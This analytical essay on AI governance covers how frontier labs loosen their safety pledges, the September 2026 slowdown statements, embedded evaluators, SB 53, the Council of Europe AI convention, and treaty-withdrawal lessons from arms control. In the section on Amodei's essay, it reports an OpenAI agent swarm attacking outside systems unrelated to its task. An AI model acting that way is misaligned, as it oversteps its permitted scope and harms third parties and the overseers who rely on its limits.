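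In a smaller revision in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The narrower rule may well have been more realistic, since staff who work directly with model weights are very hard to stop from stealing them. But when a company changes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders have little reason to believe it will keep the next one.

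Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. It said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of them reviewed externally.

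Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not acted, and one company could not achieve the highest levels of security alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

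The new commitment to publish reports is an improvement, because outsiders had less to examine between model releases under the earlier versions. But it replaced a commitment to pause, which was valuable mainly in the situation that version 3.0 excludes, where pausing would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk and allowed the company to release only those rated medium or below after safeguards. Version 2 (April 2025) kept only the high and critical levels. It allowed OpenAI to release a model rated high if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

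OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, saying it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that OpenAI also no longer generally required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models. He objected mainly to the company leaving this out of its summary of the changes.

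In the new version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The February 2025 version added recommended security levels and a way to handle models that might deceive their developers. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had just dropped, and extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally.

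Google made part of its framework conditional too. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little if only one company adopts them. It wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

### Are the clauses about rivals reasonable?

A serious argument for these clauses is that withholding a model that helps people make biological weapons prevents much less harm once a rival has released a similar one. The company that holds back also loses customers and influence, and a less careful rival may take the lead. An absolute promise would also be less believable, since investors and staff would expect the company to break it under pressure.

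Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, often without seeing them. One company's use of its clause can also give others grounds to use theirs. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. A second lowers its own safeguards to slightly above that level, as its policy allows, and a third can then cite both competitors to justify doing the same. The least careful developer has then set the standard for all three, although none has broken its own policy.

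OpenAI's clause limits the relaxing of safeguards better than the other two because it requires a public announcement and a check on total risk. Anthropic's 2024 clause was useful in that it would have obliged the company to campaign for regulation if it relaxed its safeguards. Google's is the loosest because it can apply when another company fails to adopt similar protections, even if that company does nothing dangerous.

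Amodei (2026) describes the same competitive forces more optimistically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues for a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company spreads because recruits and customers ask for it elsewhere. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may work for safeguards that are cheap or popular with staff, but it is a weaker reason to expect a company to accept a long delay. Anthropic itself decided in February 2026 not to promise such a delay on its own.

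### The slowdown statements of September 2026

The calls to slow down began among employees. A public statement by staff of frontier AI companies had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct, with details still to work out. Berkowitz notes that they still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

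*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to its task. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. By "pacing" he meant allowing enough time for companies to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm it, not halting training.

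His plan has three steps, and only the first was a commitment.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Each company for itself; Anthropic committed at once | METR started work inside Anthropic in October and published an assessment in November |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Rival companies, with government help on competition law | Six companies agreed in the White House accord to meet on standards; Amodei outlined legislation |
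| Global coordination | Governments, including China's | First steps between the US and China, which are a matter for states |

The only step Anthropic could take alone therefore does not include a slowdown. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying "any pacing commitments", but no such commitment existed yet.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would regard their statements as a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

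Amodei replies that a company or country can safely slow down only as far as its lead allows. He argues that if American companies gave up more than their lead over China, projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. The rival clauses apply the same reasoning to individual companies. His argument supports a modest slowdown now, since he believes American companies are ahead, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not announce how much of its own lead it would give up.

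A more ordinary obstacle is money. Martin points out that pacing means moving staff and computing power from making products more capable to making them safer, which pays off only if extra spending on safety brings in as much money as extra spending on capability. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to its leaked share prospectus. Neither the September statements nor the accord changed these financial incentives.

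### What Anthropic's one firm commitment has produced

Anthropic carried out the first step quickly, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

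How much an outside assessor can publish depends on its terms of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. As promised, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

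That reason is plausible, and even fits the purpose of slowing the race. METR also negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust, which makes METR's independence very important.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR fails that test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that METR has too few staff. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

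The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, while Anthropic could end METR's access. Anthropic would have to do so publicly and soon after boasting of that access, which offers some protection. The arrangement seems much better than giving no outsiders access, but much weaker than supervision by a regulator.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, compares four ways for developers to stop work on dangerous models: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a collective agreement to pause, a single auditor shared by several developers, and a legal requirement. Under the shared auditor, all participating developers pause if any one model fails its tests, and they resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The evaluators in Amodei's plan verify, report and help to assess, but their findings do not automatically trigger a pause.

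AI companies that agree with one another to limit their products may break competition law, and Amodei wants the government to help with this. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the accord, with its promise of regular meetings, could signal that federal enforcers would not act against such an agreement, though he considers this unclear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already in talks by mid-September.

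In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition that depends entirely on the company's own beliefs.

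In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis but asks why the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for the industry. The proposals may still be right, and several would restrict Anthropic too. But Anthropic's stake in the rules is a good reason for someone else to set the limit on how fast companies develop AI and decide whether a company has broken it.

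### How law turns a pledge into a duty

California has gone furthest in making companies' own policies enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The law works in four stages:

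1. The developer writes and publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
2. It must then follow that framework, and review it at least once a year.
3. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. If it breaks its framework or misses these deadlines, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

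The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. This rules out the easiest way to abandon a promise, which is to leave it on the website and stop carrying it out. The developer can still weaken its framework at any time, without permission or a good reason. It has 30 days after the change to publish an explanation, so the public may get no advance warning.

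SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, a rule that would have covered some past revisions. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, for example, Adler had to compare the two versions to find the change on fine-tuned models. People could still argue over which changes count as material.

Companies can also avoid commitments through vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. Since 2026 such disputes have concerned a legal duty as well as a company's reputation, which gives companies a new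 reason to write their frameworks loosely.

A company can also keep its voluntary commitments in a separate document from its legally enforceable ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. When it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally from that policy two months later, the state's rule on justifying changes probably did not apply, though Anthropic published its reasons anyway. SB 53 makes a promise enforceable only if it is in the compliance framework, so companies have an incentive to put the minimum there and their more ambitious promises elsewhere.

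California's fines are small for large AI companies. The maximum for one violation equals about two hours of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would have been about $138 million. Publicity and the prospect of an investigation by the attorney general may deter a company more than California's fine does.

New York's RAISE Act also uses the $500 million threshold, which is meant to spare smaller companies. Startups dispute that it does, according to Lawfare. A small developer with a very capable model can also still change its policy without explaining why, because it falls below the threshold.

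Anthropic supported both laws and a similar bill in Illinois. But Amodei now considers transparency insufficient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw models that fail, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Under such a law, a company could still rewrite its own policy but could no longer lower the standard its models had to meet.

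## How can states qualify or leave AI agreements?

States have mostly qualified AI agreements before joining them, by negotiating exemptions into the text. The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, allows only one narrow reservation, but it lets each party decide how to cover private companies. A party can leave with three to four months' notice. The convention was not yet in force in late 2026. Summit declarations and the understandings that the United States and China reached in 2026 are political commitments, so a government can drop them without giving notice.

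### Reservations and exit under the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to complain if an AI system significantly affects their rights.

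Article 34 permits only one reservation, which is for federal states. Such a state may limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states, but the convention still applies to the central government. Where only the constituent states can legislate, the central government must recommend the convention's provisions to them and encourage them to act. The United States could use this reservation to avoid promising measures that only individual states, such as California or Texas, could adopt.

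A party can denounce the convention at any time under Article 35. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Secretary General received the notice. If the notice arrived on 10 January, the three months would end on 10 April and the state would be out on 1 May. The American Convention requires a year's notice and barred withdrawal for its first five years.

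Each party to the AI convention has two years after joining to report on how it has implemented the convention, so a state could join and leave without ever reporting. Article 35, on withdrawal, also has no clause keeping a state responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. The state would remain responsible under the default Vienna rule, but the convention has no court to apply that rule. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

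### Why the choice over private companies works like a reservation

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

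Suppose a private bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. A state that chose the first option would have to apply the convention's rules on risk assessment and complaints to the bank. A state that chose the second might rely on a voluntary code for lenders. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that voluntary measures can count and that new legislation is not always necessary.

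The second option therefore has much of the same effect as a reservation, because a state uses a statement made on joining to avoid applying a set of obligations to most private activity. Legally, it is a choice between provisions rather than a reservation. The Vienna Convention has a separate rule for such choices (Article 17), which requires only that a state make its choice clear.

The choice is also more flexible than a reservation. The convention gives other parties no procedure for rejecting a declaration, and Article 3 lets a party amend its own "at any time". A state could apply the full obligations to companies when it joined, then reduce them a year later by switching to "other appropriate measures", with no notice period and no need to leave the convention. Trinidad and Tobago, by contrast, had to leave the UN complaints protocol and rejoin it to add a reservation.

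Whichever option a state chooses, its measures must conform with the convention's object and purpose, and it may not use them to cut back its existing human rights obligations. It must also do more than note that a risk exists. But no court can decide whether a state's measures are adequate, whereas the Inter-American Court was able to reject Trinidad and Tobago's condition.

The three declarations on record by October 2026 show how little a state has to disclose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces them in full. Norway and the EU chose to apply the main obligations to private actors, and the EU named its AI Act as the means. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be, although under Article 3 each party is to specify how it intends to meet the obligation.

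Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, considered the treaty not especially binding because of this opt-in design, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. He is right that the duty is weak in content, but it is still legally binding. A party would be in breach if it did nothing about private companies, but it could do very little and still argue that it had complied.

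Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds the two options hard to tell apart because even the first gives governments wide discretion over how to regulate. She also argues that the convention's principles could guide the interpretation of human rights law more generally. If the European Court of Human Rights used them this way, they could affect a state that chose the weaker option, or one that left the AI convention but remained under the court's jurisdiction.

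### How the exemptions got into the text

The first draft of the convention, from June 2022, covered both public and private actors. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that both features had disappeared by the July 2023 version. The negotiators met in confidence and states' positions remain secret, so it is hard to establish who asked for the changes. Civil society groups said the involvement of non-European states such as the United States had diluted the safeguards.

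The convention's separate treatment of the private sector drew criticism before the text was final. In a letter published by ECNL (2024), a European centre for non-profit law, civil society groups warned that the convention risked giving companies "a free pass". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called this treatment a "significant loophole". It urged member states to cover the private sector fully when they ratified, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen the convention over time.

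Some exemptions need no declaration. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption covers much of a frontier developer's work on a model before release, when developers make some of the most serious safety decisions.

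A state that enters a reservation to a treaty clause puts its exemption on record, but the AI convention does not require a government to announce that it is treating an activity as a matter of national security. The explanatory report narrows the national security exemption somewhat, since the convention still covers ordinary policing and the civilian use of systems that also have security uses. But the government makes the initial judgment about whether the exemption applies, and outsiders may never learn of it.

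The case for this flexibility is that it should attract more members. Stoyanova summarises an early feasibility study by a Council of Europe committee, which favoured a loose framework partly because states would be more willing to join it. The study also warned that detailed rules might be premature and could obstruct innovation. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes the same trade-off in human rights treaties, where stricter terms tend to mean fewer ratifications.

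So far the convention's flexibility has produced signatures but hardly any ratifications. By 23 October 2026, the EU and 20 states had signed, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No state had made the federal reservation.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then takes three to four months to enter into force. It therefore could not enter into force before February 2027, even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after that count. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 member states had signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. A two-year wait is not unusually long for a treaty. But nobody can yet say that the concessions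 on private companies led to wide membership, and 18 of the signatories have not declared which option they would choose.

### How states qualify summit declarations

Since 2023, governments have issued most of their joint statements on AI at a series of summits. These texts have no legal force and no procedure for reservations.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who held back, or what softened it |
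|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A clause allowing for different national approaches |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China took part but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Its initiatives were voluntary |

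Refusing to sign is the clearest way to disagree, but it conveys less than a reservation. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It said it agreed with much of the rest, and it joined other initiatives at the same summit. If Paris had produced a treaty that allowed reservations, Britain might have accepted most of it and recorded its objections to particular clauses.

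The United States refused to sign for a different reason. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain had complained partly that the text did too little on security, but the list of signatories does not distinguish its position from the American one.

A government can also let a text through but state its disagreement separately, warning other governments not to expect much cooperation. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, with an annex that covered AI governance, Argentina dissociated itself from it. At the Delhi summit, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the summit's declaration.

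The least visible way to qualify an agreement is to weaken its text before anyone signs. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build safety policies while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording gives every signatory leeway similar to that in El Salvador's constitutional reservation, and no government had to ask for it publicly.

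It is hard to prove that a summit declaration was weakened, because governments rarely publish the drafts. The United States may have endorsed the Delhi text because it contained no specific commitments. Weak wording alone cannot explain why it refused the Paris statement, though, since that was not binding either. The Delhi text's emphasis on spreading AI's economic benefits probably suited the Trump administration better than the Paris title, with its reference to "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

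### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The public accounts of that meeting differ:

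- Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.
- China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

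These accounts are compatible but describe different promises. Bessent's version concerns military decisions, while China's is broader and vaguer. A government could claim to honour China's version while giving weapons considerable autonomy, as long as a human could switch them off.

An unwritten promise can be legally binding. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it expressly allows that oral ones may also bind states. In the *Eastern Greenland* case of 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. The minister had written down his words, however, and Norway did not deny that he had said them. After Shenzhen, by contrast, there was no agreed wording to enforce and no sign that either leader meant to take on a legal duty.

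The November understanding has no exit clause, notice period or depositary, so either government could abandon it without any formal act. A government could stop following it, or say that it had only ever agreed to its own version. Other states might not find out, since they would have to observe how each military uses AI.

A written promise would help even without a treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Either could still change its policy, but it would have to contradict its own statement. Their reluctance to make a similar commitment on military AI in general looks deliberate. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both countries declined to join 35 others in a declaration that affirmed human responsibility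 for AI-powered weapons.

The September dialogue is just as easy to end, because either side can decline to schedule the next meeting. China did this with several military and climate talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Regular high-level military contacts resumed only after a summit more than a year later. An incident channel may last longer than a promise about weapons, since each government wants to hear quickly if the other has lost control of a system. But if the channel closed during a political crisis, the two sides would lose it when they most needed it.

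### When a new government inherits an unratified commitment

In the United States, a change of government reversed an AI commitment that had never become a treaty obligation. At Bletchley in November 2023, the Biden administration endorsed greater transparency from companies developing frontier AI. Two days before the summit, Biden had signed an executive order that gave this commitment some legal force at home by requiring developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests.

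Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not have to get a vote in Congress or notify the other Bletchley governments. The revocation removed the main domestic measure behind the US promise, but the United States never withdrew its endorsement of the declaration. Three weeks after the revocation, it refused to sign the Paris summit statement.

A new government does not always reverse course. Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024, kept the AI safety institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded, and signed the Council of Europe convention that September. Reversal seems to depend on whether the new government disagrees with the policy.

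Biden's administration also signed the Council of Europe convention. As of October 2026, Trump's had neither ratified it nor formally renounced the signature. The United States could end the limited duty that comes with signing by sending a letter, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

Ratification would have slowed a reversal only slightly. If the convention had been in force in January 2025 and the United States had been a party, with a declaration applying the full obligations to private companies, Trump could have amended that declaration at once. If he had given notice of withdrawal on his first day, the country would have left the convention on 1 May.

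## Which lessons from human rights treaties carry over to AI accords?

The drafting lessons carry over reasonably well, but the low rate of exits from human rights treaties is a poor guide to how long an AI accord would last. A government loses very little when a neighbour abandons a human rights treaty, whereas a government or frontier developer may lose its lead if a rival leaves an accord that limits AI development. That makes such an accord more like an arms control treaty. It still needs notice periods and duties that continue after withdrawal, but negotiators have to design them around what a rival could build before the others react.

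### Who loses when a party leaves

When Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention, its prisoners lost access to the Inter-American Court for later abuses, but Barbados and Jamaica were no worse off and had no need to respond. Human rights treaties protect individuals rather than exchange benefits between states, and the Court relied on this in OC-2/82 when it held that a ratification needs no other state's acceptance.

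A limit on AI development differs from a human rights treaty. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size, and each accepts the limit because the other does too. If one leaves, the other is still restricted but no longer benefits from the first country's restraint, so it has a reason to leave as well. If either expects the other to leave, it has a reason to leave first.

The comparison with human rights treaties fails mostly for limits on how powerful AI models may become or how fast companies may develop them. It fits the Council of Europe's AI convention well because that convention mainly protects people from the governments and companies that use AI on them. And if one government stops using a channel for reporting AI incidents, the other loses information but does not fall behind.

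A government's temptation to leave an AI accord depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt work towards AI much smarter than humans. They call the incentive to cheat "illusory" because they expect such a system to endanger everyone, including the country that builds it. If both governments believed this, neither would want to leave as long as it trusted the other to stay. But a government that thinks disaster unlikely and expects large military gains would see an advantage in leaving, and a government could come to that view after joining.

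### Courts, speed, secrecy and companies

The comparison also weakens in other ways.

| Point of comparison | American Convention | Accord limiting AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges disputes | A court and a commission | Probably the members themselves |
| How fast the rules go out of date | Slowly | Within a few years |
| How breaches come to light | Victims complain | Inspectors, intelligence agencies or whistleblowers must find them |
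| Who has to change their behaviour | Mostly the state's own officials | Mostly private companies |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no court. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would settle disputes. The Council would have to agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own facilities. To compensate, each would use its own intelligence to check on the other. Without a court to sever an invalid reservation or rule on a disputed exit, drafters have to settle more of these questions in the text itself.

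Unlike a ban on torture, a limit on computing power goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. They propose prohibiting training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitoring those above 10<sup>22</sup>. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match the capability of a 10<sup>24</sup> run while staying below the monitoring threshold. They therefore also propose restricting research into better algorithms and letting a technical body adjust the rules.

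An AI accord has to become stricter just to keep the same effect. Helfer argued that Caribbean governments left human rights bodies because their obligations had grown beyond what they had accepted. The same grievance seems likely with an AI accord, because under Scher and colleagues' draft an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees. A country such as India or Brazil could be bound by a change that only the United States and China had approved, and its only remedy would be to leave.

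Breaches of an AI accord would also be harder to detect. A prisoner or a lawyer can report a violation of the American Convention, but a forbidden training run has no obvious victim and may take place in a guarded building. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips and requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. They would also protect whistleblowers and interview researchers. They acknowledge that a small research project on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

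Finally, only states can join a treaty, so a developer's duties depend on national law. This may slow an exit, because a government that withdraws must still change any domestic statute before its companies are free of those duties. But a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues' draft makes each government responsible for preventing the part of the work that takes place on its territory.

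A joint pledge among companies has even less in common with the American Convention. The companies compete directly, and existing pledges let a company leave without notice. Companies could borrow some useful wording from human rights law, but it gives them no way to enforce the pledge.

### What rivals did when arms treaties ended

Arms control is a better test of how rivals respond. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must send its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council.

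North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to visit sites it had not opened to them. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, recount what followed in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and talks with the United States led to a 1994 deal that restrained its plutonium production. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

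When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1993, it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev think neither reason met the treaty's standard. *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (KCNA, 2003) blamed American hostility and denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

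The Security Council did not stop North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 or 2003, mainly because China would not support action against North Korea. It imposed sanctions only after the 2006 nuclear test. The treaty's drafters had required states to notify the Council when withdrawing, but the Council could impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members vetoed them. The Inter-American Court's call for states to respond to suspicious withdrawals also depends on political will.

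No state except North Korea has left the NPT in more than half a century, although many people expected others to follow. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned of further defections and of neighbours seeking their own nuclear weapons. South Korea and Japan had the most to fear, but American promises to defend them probably made such weapons seem less necessary. In an AI accord, a small ally might rely on a larger one in this way, but neither the United States nor China could.

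The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) counts North Korea among the NPT's 191 parties and describes its withdrawal as legally contested. This has not prevented North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal. Venezuela's continuous membership of the American Convention can help a victim obtain a judgment, but a formal finding that a state never left an AI accord would do little to help a rival that the state had overtaken.

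The American withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty affected a rival more directly. The treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

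The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which had never entered into force. But the two countries had signed a new treaty on reducing warheads weeks earlier. In 2018 President Putin presented missiles designed to evade American defences as a response to the withdrawal. Russia could respond slowly because it had far more missiles than the planned defences could stop. A country that fell behind in AI might not have years to respond, especially if AI systems were speeding up their own development.

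New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without either side giving notice of withdrawal. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two countries extended the treaty in 2021 by the five years it allowed, Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

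Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but gave no formal answer. After the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, warned that Russia could move ahead quickly if both sides began putting stored warheads back on missiles.

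In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that by late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks were overdue. Its spokesman said any negotiation would take a long time.

After a treaty expires, each side may keep to its limits for a while as long as the other does, but each then needs to know what the other is doing. Even before New START expired, the United States assessed that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. An AI accord with a fixed end date would carry the same risk unless it required its members to begin negotiating a replacement well before that date.

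### How much of a lead does a leaver gain?

In a hypothetical case, two rivals, A and B, belong to an accord that requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. A gives notice in month 0. B takes two months to decide and then gives notice too. The result depends on the exit rule.

| Exit rule | A is free in | B is free in | A's lead | What happens to the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every leaver serves its own 12 months | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months | Continues without A and B |
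| One exit releases every member | Month 12 | Month 12 | None | Ends |
| B may leave on the same day as A if it gives notice before then | Month 12 | Month 12 | None | Continues for the other members |

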